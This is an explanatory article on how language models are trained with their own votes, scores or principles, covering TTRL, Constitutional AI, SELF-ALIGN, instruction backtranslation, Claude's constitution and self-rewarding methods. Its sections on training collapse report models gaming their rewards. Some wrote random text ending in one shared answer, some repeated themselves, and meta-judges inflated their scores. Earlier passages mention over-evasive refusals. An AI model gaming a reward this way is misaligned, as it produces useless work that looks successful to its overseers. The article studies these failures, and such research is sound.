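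True answers still did better over a full run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps each way and tested it on MATH-500:

| Trained with | Gain for a single attempt (points) | Gain for the majority of 64 attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 23.7 | 2.6 |
| True answers | 26.2 | 9.9 |

Voting mainly taught the model to give on the first try the answer it already gave most often, but it also taught the model a little more. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems, none of which were in the training run. After training, its most common answer was right on 13 of those 66.

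### How the training collapses

After their model's accuracy on DAPO fell, Shafayat and colleagues found that it was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. These responses were useless, but they earned the highest possible reward under the researchers' standard because all 32 answers agreed. They would have earned almost nothing if graded against a fixed list of answers.

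A group that includes several of TTRL's developers later studied such failures systematically. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, begin with a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that an attempt gives the majority answer. If training fully optimized the voting reward for one round, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from that round's starting model, the new probability would be

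p′ = p·e^(1/β) / ( p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. This strengthens whatever preference the model started with, so He and colleagues call it "sharpening". When they trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

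Other methods reward the model directly for confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own words, rather than using votes to measure what it favours. He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All five helped at first, but performance eventually declined in nearly every setting they tried, in different ways. One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. If each has probability 0.9, ten tokens score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003, so the model learned to give answers that were too short. Two others reward low average uncertainty per token, which the model achieved by repeating itself. The fourth, self-certainty, measures how far the model is from treating every possible next token as equally likely. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and voting, but even the most stable settings they found collapsed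 after about 1,000 steps.

During 600 steps of training by voting, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The small number of questions probably explains why TTRL held up on AIME 2024, which has 30. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon agrees with itself on so few questions, after which every attempt earns the same reward and there is nothing more to learn. With thousands of questions, it keeps finding new ones on which its answers disagree, and giving the same answer to everything becomes the easy way to reach agreement. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on 32 problems for which almost every initial vote was wrong, and the model still improved on other tests.

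The choice of model matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that long training with votes or self-certainty failed on every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had specialised in mathematics. That model stayed stable with votes but broke down after about 200 steps with self-certainty. Many of the good results come from the Qwen family, and Wilson and colleagues caution that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. But TTRL also raised Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, so the gains aren't confined to Qwen.

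### Attempts to prevent it

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, was enough to show when to stop. This works well, but it requires human answers, which the method was meant to avoid. Training only on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities needs no human answers, and it prevented collapse through three passes over the data.

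They also tried taking all the votes from the original model before training, so that the model in training could no longer influence its own answer key. Training became more stable and the results were about as good. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that votes from the frozen original were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but moved the model much less in the right direction. Both groups may be right, because they used different models, and the first measured accuracy over a long run while Wilson and colleagues measured the direction of single updates. Votes from the original model could guide training less well but also be harder to exploit.

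Other remedies try to make the vote more reliable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes votes on rephrased versions of each question. On three models, its voting accuracy held steady while that of plain voting fell sharply. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the majority is strong, and otherwise relies more on marking unlikely answers as wrong. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most such methods still depend on how often an answer appears.

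This dependence has a limit that more attempts can't remove. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of error in a vote. The first is due to chance. With eight attempts, the most frequent answer may not be the one the model gives most often in the long run, and more attempts reduce this error. The second occurs when the model's most common answer is wrong. More attempts then only make that answer's lead clearer, and you generally can't tell from the votes whether the majority is correct. That takes information from outside the model, such as an answer key or a program that can test the answer. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) use such a program, training a model on practice problems it writes itself, whose solutions a Python interpreter can check.

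## Constitutional AI and SELF-ALIGN: principles written by people

A program can check a sum but can't look up whether a reply is harmful. In RLHF, people judge this by comparing tens of thousands of responses, and they rarely write down their criteria. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote their criteria as a short list of principles and had language models do the comparing. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) calls the list a constitution and describes the method as training a harmless assistant "through self-improvement".

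### Critique and revision

Constitutional AI starts with a model that Anthropic had already trained by RLHF, using only people's judgments of helpfulness. This model will attempt almost any request, including requests for help with crimes. To elicit harmful answers, the researchers used 42,496 prompts from crowdworkers who had tried to get models to produce them, a practice known as red teaming. A base model wrote another 140,335 prompts in the same style.

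In one example, the prompt is a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. A script then adds a ready-made request to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the reply. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The script adds another ready-made request, to rewrite the reply without such content, and the model's new version advises against the hacking. The script joins this version to the original prompt and drops everything in between.

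At this stage, a principle is a pair of requests, one for a critique and one for a revision. The researchers wrote 16 of them, many nearly alike. Each prompt goes through four rounds of critique and revision, and the script picks a principle at random for each round. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

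The researchers use the revisions from all four rounds to fine-tune a base model, which is a different model from the one that wrote them. To keep it useful, they also train it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts written by people. They call the result SL-CAI (SL for supervised learning).

### Comparison under a principle

The second stage works like RLHF, except that a model replaces the people who judge harm. SL-CAI generates two responses to each red-team prompt. A "feedback model", usually a base model, then receives the conversation, a principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage too. One is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

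The script doesn't need the feedback model to write anything. It reads off the probabilities of the two possible answers and turns them into a label:

t = p(A) / ( p(A) + p(B) )

If (A) has probability 0.06 and (B) has 0.02, then t is 0.75. A preference model, also called a reward model, learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores matches the label. A label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points. These graded labels worked much better than recording the winner as 1 and the loser as 0. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 75% were right about 75% of the time.

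In a second version, the helpful RLHF model acts as the feedback model and reasons step by step before it chooses. Once it has written an argument for (A), it gives (A) almost all of the probability. A label of 99% corresponds to a lead of 4.6 points, and training on such labels produced a model with more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited every label to between 40% and 60%, which caps the lead at about 0.4 points but still lets the model choose the better response.

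The preference model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 comparisons in which people judged helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains SL-CAI to write responses that the preference model scores highly. The result is the final model, RL-CAI.

| Work | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | crowdworkers and a base model |
| First answers, critiques and revisions | the helpful RLHF model |
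| Learning from the revisions | a base model, which becomes SL-CAI |
| Pairs of responses to compare | SL-CAI |
| Verdicts on harm | a base model, or the helpful RLHF model when it reasons first |
| Verdicts on helpfulness | crowdworkers |
| Scores during reinforcement learning | the preference model |
| Principles and worked examples | the researchers |

Constitutional AI uses at least four models, if SL-CAI and the preference model count separately from the models they started as. Bai and colleagues write that "the language model itself" generates the labels for harm, and shortly afterwards they call the feedback model "independent". Both descriptions are partly right, because the models come from one series that Anthropic trained, but the model that judges a response isn't the one that wrote it.

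In the sense of training without human labels, "self" applies to Constitutional AI only for harm. People still supply all the helpfulness labels, which also taught the first model to follow requests such as "rewrite this". Bai and colleagues expected that researchers could eventually do without these labels too, but said their ultimate goal was to make human supervision more efficient rather than remove it.

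### Whether the critiques were needed

Crowdworkers talked with two models at a time and chose the better response at each turn. They judged RL-CAI less harmful than a model trained entirely on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness. SL-CAI alone did worse on harm than the model trained on human labels, so the comparisons in the second stage accounted for much of the reduction in harm.

The result somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. When Anthropic collected the older human labels, its workers picked the less harmful response, which often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, the researchers told workers to prefer a response that explained its objection. The older model was therefore judged by a standard it had not been trained to meet, while the constitutional method was designed for that standard from the start.

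Bai and colleagues also tried asking for revisions without critiques. A preference model trained on human judgments of harm scored the small models' revisions higher when a critique came first, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large models. The researchers read some critiques by their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found them sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated.

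An example in Constitutional AI starts with a question about how to steal from a grocery store without being caught. The model's first revision condemns theft and suggests food banks. In the second critique, the model calls this answer perfect, but it revises the answer anyway. By the fourth round, its critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the conversation had not mentioned children.

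Constitutional AI counts as a "self-" method because the model critiques its own responses before revising them. At the largest scale tested, the revisions were about as good without the critiques, but they still needed the request to remove harmful content, which people wrote. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That is a weak reason if the critiques have little effect on the revisions, because they then reveal little about why the model revised as it did.

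Adding more principles also had no significant effect on the harm scores, although the researchers expected it to make the responses more varied, which helps reinforcement learning. Many of the principles were near-duplicates, so a general instruction to be less harmful may have had most of the effect of the full list.

### SELF-ALIGN: starting from a base model

A base model can't be relied on to criticise and rewrite on request, so Constitutional AI has to begin with RLHF. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SELF-ALIGN, a method designed to avoid that step. SELF-ALIGN turns Meta's base model LLaMA-65b into an assistant called Dromedary in four stages.

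LLaMA first writes the questions, using the Self-Instruct pipeline and its 175 seed tasks. Sun and colleagues added 20 prompts for kinds of question that a model can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as those that need real-time information or legal expertise. LLaMA generates topics for each kind, such as "water", and then writes questions about them. The two procedures produced about 367,000 prompts.

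In the second stage, LLaMA is prompted to answer the questions according to 16 principles, each with a short name such as "ethical", "candor" or "dated knowledge". The prompt begins with the principles, followed by five worked examples, which together take up about 1,800 tokens. In one example, the question is who is president of the United States in 2025. Before answering, under the heading "internal thoughts", the assistant describes itself as helpful, ethical and reliable, notes that its knowledge ends in 2021, and concludes, "I should adhere to rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor), and 12 (dated knowledge)."

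Sun and colleagues wrote those thoughts themselves. LLaMA is a base model, so after five examples in which an assistant talks about its rules in the first person, it continues the sixth in the same way. Because the word "I" in its later thoughts follows the examples, it is very little evidence about the model.

The wording of the answers also carried over to the finished Dromedary. The answer to the president question begins with "As an AI language model", followed by an admission of ignorance and then "However, I can give you the following information". When asked how to get into someone else's online accounts, Dromedary also begins with "As an AI language model", declines, and continues "However, I can offer the following information".

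The third stage is "principle engraving". After filtering out poor responses, Sun and colleagues have 258,878 questions with answers. They delete the principles, worked examples and thoughts, and fine-tune the original LLaMA on only the questions and answers. The fine-tuned model answers in the new style without any rules in its prompt. On alignment benchmarks, it did better than the unmodified LLaMA with the rules in its prompt.

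This model's answers were too short, and it sometimes recited passages from Wikipedia that didn't address the question. In the last stage, "verbose cloning", the researchers prompted the model to write at length and fine-tuned a fresh copy of LLaMA on 358,777 of the longer answers.

### How Dromedary did in 2023

Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model gives true answers to misleading questions, and on the HHH evaluation, in which a model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses. Scores are percentages.

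| Model | TruthfulQA: true and informative | HHH: overall | HHH: harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65b | 53 | 77 | 71 |
| Alpaca (65b version) | 47 | 79 | 76 |
| Dromedary before verbose cloning | 57 | 85 | 91 |
| Dromedary, final | 61 | 83 | 91 |
| Vicuna-13b | 84 | not given | not given |
| ChatGPT | not given | 87 | 95 |

Dromedary improved most over LLaMA on harmlessness, as one would expect from principles that are mostly about behavior. Longer answers made it more informative but slightly worse at picking the better response, which the researchers call a "verbose tax". Vicuna, a smaller model trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, scored much higher on TruthfulQA. When GPT-4 compared answers to 80 general questions, Dromedary beat text-davinci-003 and Alpaca but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna.

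Dromedary scored 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, higher than GPT-4 and a record at the time. But Sun and colleagues had changed how the model ranked the options and took the other models' scores from OpenAI, so the results weren't directly comparable. The team left human evaluation to future work.

The SELF-ALIGN team later built Dromedary-2 on the newer LLaMA-2, with better worked examples, and reported that it improved on Dromedary even without verbose cloning. The newer base model may explain some of the improvement. Still, rewriting five human-written examples could apparently replace a whole stage of training.

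### "Self-alignment from scratch"

Sun and colleagues describe SELF-ALIGN as "self-alignment from scratch" because it is "independent from the existence of well-aligned LLMs like ChatGPT or GPT-4", which they call the main difference between their approach and others. Alpaca and Vicuna, by contrast, learned from text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, which companies had aligned with large amounts of human feedback, so the smaller models "indirectly inherit the dependence" on that feedback.

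This is the no-teacher sense of "self", and the argument connects it with the no-human-labels sense. A start-up that trains its model on a chatbot's answers may employ no human labelers, but the chatbot's developer employed many. Sun and colleagues therefore count a teacher model's outputs as annotations. In their comparison, SELF-ALIGN uses fewer than 300 lines of human writing and Alpaca uses 52,000 annotations, nearly all written by text-davinci-003. Counted this way, a method avoids relying on human labelers only if it also avoids a teacher.

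SELF-ALIGN comes close to meeting its own definition, since its only model-written answers come from LLaMA and its fine-tuned versions. Sun and colleagues did use modified versions of 910 short exchanges from the Vicuna project to teach Dromedary to identify itself correctly, but these make up about a third of one percent of the training data in the third stage. They also drew on other work less directly when they brainstormed the principles, taking inspiration from Constitutional AI and Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. This gave them examples of aligned behaviour to work from, although they didn't use an aligned model as a teacher.

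By the same definition, Constitutional AI isn't "from scratch", because its first stage trains a base model on revisions written by a model that had already been through RLHF.

### Instruction backtranslation: the responses come from the web

A few months after SELF-ALIGN, researchers at Meta used "self-alignment" for a method that divides the work between people and the model differently. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), people have already written the responses, and the model generates instructions to match them. For instance, a web page on repotting a cactus might be a good answer to a question that its author was never asked.

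The method begins with 3,200 pairs of instructions and responses written by people. Li and colleagues fine-tune one copy of LLaMA on these pairs to produce an instruction from a response. It then writes instructions for about 502,000 passages from the web, a step they call "self-augmentation". Another copy, fine-tuned on the same pairs in the usual direction, rates each new pair on a five-point scale, which they call "self-curation". They train a new model on the best pairs and the original 3,200. That model rates all the new pairs again, and they use the 41,821 in the top group for the final training run.

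Li and colleagues found the ratings essential, because training on more unrated pairs did not make the model better at following instructions. With the rated pairs, their 65-billion-parameter model, Humpback, beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written examples from the same source, won 71.8%. Humpback, which had no teacher, still did worse than a 33-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, which had one and won 89.0%.

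Fine-tuning computes the loss only on the response, so Humpback is trained to produce web passages and human-written answers, never text written by a model. People write the responses and the model judges them, which is the reverse of RLHF, yet instruction backtranslation is the method with the "self-" prefix.

The terms "self-augmentation" and "self-curation" are accurate in that the model does supply the tasks and the verdicts. For the method as a whole, Li and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, stress the absence of supervision from other models. They class Humpback as "non-distilled", meaning that no external model such as ChatGPT supplied supervision of any kind. The two groups define "alignment" differently. For Li and colleagues, an aligned model is one that follows instructions well, while Sun and colleagues define alignment as being comprehensive, respectful and compliant, and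 explicitly distinguish it from following simple instructions.

### Following rules that someone else wrote

In Constitutional AI and SELF-ALIGN, people wrote the principles, and the model applied them, chose among them or learned them through training. It is still unsettled whether a model can be said to align itself, as "self" suggests to most readers.

A general principle usually doesn't settle which of two responses is better. Suppose a user asks how to lose five kilos in two weeks. One response sets out a strict diet with warnings, and the other declines and explains why crash diets fail. Under one principle, the feedback model has to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give, though such people could disagree. From 182,831 choices of this kind, the preference model has learned many distinctions that appear in none of the 16 principles.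 Similarly, an examiner whose marking scheme rewards "a convincing argument" has to decide what is convincing, and her decisions become part of the standard.

I think this reply is largely right, and it blurs the line between standard and verdicts.

This establishes less than it seems to because, although the model had discretion, the researchers could still correct its judgment. When over-trained models became too harsh, or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most red-team prompts, Bai and colleagues tried rewriting the principles to steer the feedback model away from over-reactive and accusatory responses. They also capped its confidence. Even their evidence that models judge harm well rests on 438 comparisons they wrote and ranked themselves, so it measures how often a model agreed with them.

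In SELF-ALIGN, the model, LLaMA, picks the principles that suit each question, whereas in Constitutional AI a script draws them at random. LLaMA's picks varied sensibly. It mostly chose the principles on reasoning, working step by step and creativity for ordinary prompts, and those on reciting knowledge and giving balanced perspectives for deliberately difficult ones. If it had picked "creative" for the question about the president, it might have answered with fiction. But it could only choose from the list, and the worked examples had shown it how to choose.

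A model that absorbs rules written by people might end up with values that are its own in every sense that matters, but "self-aligned" would still be the wrong word for how it got them. People rarely write their own rules either. A woman whose parents raised her to be honest is honest herself, but she didn't bring herself up. "Engraving" is more accurate because it implies that someone else did the work. Dromedary also didn't fully absorb its principles, as Sun and colleagues found that it occasionally broke them by making up information.

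### Who writes the principles now

Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Sun and colleagues recommended the same for theirs. In 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its assistant, Claude. According to Fortune (2026), it was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic presented it as a way to give a model explicit values instead of values implied by large amounts of human feedback.

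The constitution that replaced it in January 2026 is a long explanatory document. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally favour good judgment over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. They keep a few absolute prohibitions and try to explain those too. Ideally, they write, Claude would understand its situation well enough to construct for itself any rules they might come up with. The reply about judgment is thus now part of the design, and a model trained this way has much more to interpret than one choosing between (A) and (B).

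The list of authors includes "several Claude models". Askell wrote most of the text, and the acknowledgements credit the models with giving feedback on drafts and, in many cases, writing first-draft text for the human authors. The document also names sixteen outside commenters. The models therefore contributed to the wording of the standard, unlike in the methods of 2022 and 2023, although Askell and colleagues do not identify the passages.

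Anthropic reports that Claude also uses the constitution to construct training data and rank responses, which can then be used to train future versions. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, considers creating and grading training data a more important use of such documents than giving the model instructions. Speaking for himself, not Anthropic, he suggests that the constitution may be closer to a guide for raising the model than to a law it tries to follow.

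This comes closer to a Claude model aligning Claude than anything in the 2022 method did, but it would still be too strong to say that Claude aligns itself, because existing models commented on the drafts and the document shapes their successors. Askell and colleagues mention contributions from the model being trained only as a future possibility. Anthropic also trained the commenting models, so their suggestions partly reflect its earlier choices.

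Anthropic has since asked Claude models what they think of the result. *Section 7*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company showed four models the full constitution 25 times each. Mythos Preview endorsed it in the opening sentence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed it consistently, after working through some tensions, but Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 48% of its responses and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. *Section 7* also reports that all 25 of Mythos Preview's responses noted that it is circular to ask a model to evaluate the document it was trained on. This caution is right, because although self-government plausibly requires endorsing one's standards, approval that training may have produced is poor evidence of self-government. Approving a text afterwards is also different from writing it.

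*Claude's Constitution*, a companion page to the same summary, says the models were also asked what they would change. Anthropic decides whether such answers lead to changes. Askell and colleagues want to know if Claude disagrees with the document after reflection, and they hope to develop more formal ways of finding out. They say they would have to balance any changes against other considerations, including commercial strategy. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi proposes that Anthropic make a firmer commitment to always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus about amendments, and to announce publicly when it overrides either of them. Under this proposal, the model still could not refuse an amendment.

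## Self-Rewarding Language Models: one model answers and scores

Constitutional AI used one model to write responses, another to compare them and a third to score them during reinforcement learning. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a single model to write and score responses. They objected that the reward model in RLHF learns from human preferences, so human ability may limit it. They also objected that developers freeze the reward model before training the language model with it, so it can't improve as the language model does.

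### From M0 to M3

The researchers, at Meta and New York University, number their checkpoints starting with M0, which is Meta's base model Llama 2 70B. They fine-tune M0 on two sets of seed data to produce M1. The first set has 3,200 instructions with responses, all written by people for the public dataset Open Assistant. The second has 1,630 examples of judging, each with a question, a response, a short justification and a score out of five.

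M1 then produces the training data for M2. It writes four responses to each new prompt. A script places each response in a judging prompt, and M1 writes a justification and a score three times, because its scores vary between attempts. The script averages the three scores and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, or drops the prompt if they tie. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs turns M1 into M2. M2 then goes through the same steps, and DPO on 6,942 new pairs turns it into M3.

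The judging prompt uses a five-point additive rubric. A response earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being well organized and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous.

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and M1 writes and scores four responses as follows (the scores are invented):

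| Response | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: blot it with cold water, then use wool detergent | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| B: a long, well-organized guide that recommends hot water | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| C: take it to a dry cleaner | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |
| D: a history of stain removal with one useful tip | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |

The script pairs B with C, and DPO makes B more probable relative to C. The script discards responses A and D, and the pair doesn't record how far apart the scores were. Hot water can shrink wool, so B is bad advice, but the procedure can catch this error only through M1's scoring.

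Yuan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only on responses with a perfect score, much as STaR keeps only the attempts that reach the right answer. They added 11,254 such responses to the seed data and found no improvement, so the contrast with a worse response seems to have been essential.

### What people and other models supplied

The researchers wrote the rubric, and its wording strongly affected the model's judging. They compared it with the rubric from instruction backtranslation, which describes five grades instead of adding up points. A model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 responses put two answers in the same order as human rankings 65.1% of the time with the additive rubric and 26.6% with the other. None of the later training changed the model's judging by as much.

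The judging examples also depended on people. Open Assistant contains several human-written responses to each prompt, with human rankings. The same fine-tuned model wrote justifications and scores for these responses, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the human rankings. STaR filters its examples in a similar way, but uses known answers instead of human rankings. When the researchers left out the judging examples, the model's scores were typically 4, which produced so many ties that the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. These models still improved, but were far worse than those trained with the judging examples.

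Llama 2-Chat 70B, a fixed model that Meta had aligned with more than a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts using the Self-Instruct procedure. In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues report that M1, M2 and M3 can write prompts too. In a manual check, each produced new instructions in all 30 trials, although M2 and M3 tended to start answering them as well. The researchers did not train a model on prompts it had written itself.

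Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, helped decide when to stop training. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous checkpoint's answers. None of Claude 2's text entered the training data, but its comparisons influenced which checkpoints became M2 and M3.

After M1, the responses and verdicts therefore fit both the data-source and no-teacher senses of "self", but the tasks fit neither. People and Claude 2 shared control of the procedure. People supplied no labels after the seed data, but the judging would have worked much worse without the human rankings.

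### Results in 2024

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. M3 had a higher win rate than Claude 2 (17.19%) and an older version of GPT-4 (15.76%). The table also shows each model's agreement with human rankings when it acts as a judge, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
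| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average length of answers on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

The researchers acknowledge that some of the rise in the win rate may be due to longer answers, which judges tend to rate higher. They found the same trend when they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer. That makes the improvement more credible, though people can also favour long answers.

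The method did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning on AlpacaEval. The researchers concluded that it mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. They suspect the lack of gains was partly due to the Open Assistant prompts, which include few reasoning tasks. The rubric can't have helped either, since it describes a useful answer but includes no way to check a calculation.

Judging improved by 13.6 points when the researchers added the 1,630 judging examples. It improved by another 3 points over the two rounds of self-rewarding, even though those rounds contained no judging examples. The researchers suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following the instruction to judge.

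### Why the name fits

In RLHF and Constitutional AI, the reward model stays the same during training. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the same parameters produce the answers and the scores, so training changes both. M2, which scored the data for M3, agreed with people slightly more often than M1 had. Of the methods so far, this one best fits a reflexive sense of "self", because the model is rewarded according to its own scores.

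The "self" in "Self-Rewarding" covers the scores but not the rubric, which stayed the same in every round and which the model could not change. Yuan and colleagues accurately describe themselves as in charge when they write that "we can make it self-modify its own training set".

### When wrong scores become training data

When the same model answers and judges, training can make its judgments better or worse. If M1 overrates long, confident answers like the guide to hot water, M2 will write more of them. M2 then scores the answers for the next round of training, and it may favor such answers even more than M1 did. A frozen reward model also has faults, but they don't grow during training. Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations and left open how far such errors might accumulate.

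*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) points out that self-rewarding trains the model to answer but not to judge, and adds a third role for the same model, the "meta-judge". As judge, the model scores each response 11 times. For every prompt, a script picks the response whose scores vary most, and the meta-judge compares pairs of judgments of that response and decides which follows the rubric better. DPO then trains the model on pairs of judgments as well as pairs of responses.

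The researchers at Meta and two American universities applied this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already tuned model. To stop answers from growing longer, they preferred the shortest response among those with nearly the top score. After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge apparently helped.

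The judge improved less clearly. On 170 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had compared, the original model agreed with GPT-4's choice 56.0% of the time, and the final model 57.4%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last through later rounds.

The meta-judge can correct some of the judge's errors, but nothing corrects its own, and it also developed a bias toward high scores. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge therefore learned to give high scores. On a fixed set of responses from the original model, its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. This inflation left less room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

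An outside judge can give worse results, however. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the model's own scores with those of Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters. After one round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. They suspected that Starling favoured long answers.

### What happens without a correction

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, found much more serious damage in smaller models. They worked with versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 that have about 7 billion parameters. Models of this size were poor at scoring with a rubric, and training on such scores made them worse from the first round. The researchers therefore mostly used a different reward, which compares the response's probability under the current model with its probability under the starting model:

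reward = log pₜ(y|x) − log p₀(y|x)

Here y is the response and pₜ gives the model's probabilities in round t. The reward is high if training has made the response much more probable. This reward already appears in the DPO loss, so the model doesn't need to write a judgment.

The researchers measured average accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers, mostly on science, common sense and school mathematics. M1 is again the model after fine-tuning on seed data:

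| Model and source of the reward | M1 | M2 | M3 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, its own reward | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 | not given |
| Llama-2, its own reward with CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 | not given |
| Llama-2, outside judge | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 | not given |
| Llama-3, its own reward | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3, its own reward with CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3, outside judge | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | not given |

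The outside judge, a separate reward model, had a large advantage because it also had access to the tasks' correct answers. Even so, a lack of useful training data can't explain why Llama-2 lost nine points under its own reward, since the same procedure with better verdicts raised its score by ten.

The researchers blame overconfidence. The procedure picks a winner even when two responses are about equally good, and DPO treats that choice as certain. To test how stable these choices were, they had successive checkpoints of Llama-3 rank the same five responses. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. It averaged −0.22 between M1 and M2, so the two checkpoints disagreed on more pairs than they agreed on.

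CREAM uses this disagreement as a warning. Let C be the share of pairs that the current and previous checkpoints put in the same order, which equals (τ + 1)/2. For a winner w and a loser l, the training loss becomes

loss = C · DPO(w over l) + (1 − C) · DPO(l over w)

If the checkpoints always agree, C is 1 and this is ordinary DPO. C falls to 0.5 if they agree half the time, and training then pushes the model to treat both responses alike. In the first round, C averaged 0.39, so the reversed pair had more weight than the original. Llama-3 improved anyway, which suggests that its first rankings contained little information.

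Agreement between checkpoints makes a verdict more stable, but not necessarily correct. M2 learned from M1's scores, so the two may well share a mistake. Even with CREAM, the models ranked no more than about 70% of pairs correctly. Methods that reward a majority answer have the same weakness.

### When the answers become too similar

A perfect judge wouldn't solve every problem. In each round, the preferred and rejected responses come from the same model, so as the model improves, its worst answers improve too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, show why this weakens DPO. One training step on a pair changes the parameters in proportion to

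β · (1 − σ(d)) · [ ∇log p(w|x) − ∇log p(l|x) ]

where d is β times the bracketed difference in the DPO loss. The expression in brackets here is the change that makes w more probable minus the change that makes l more probable. When the two responses are nearly the same, these changes cancel out and the model learns almost nothing.

The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B by ordinary self-rewarding for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the response pairs. The score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The smaller gap also worsens the overconfidence problem, because the closer two responses are in quality, the more the choice between them depends on chance.

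The method draws the two responses from different checkpoints. For the rejected response, the script uses the starting model's worst answer if it scores below the current model's worst. It then trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs and uses that model's best answer as the preferred response if it scores higher than the current model's best. The current model scores all the answers. After two rounds, which took about as much computing as four ordinary rounds, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding.

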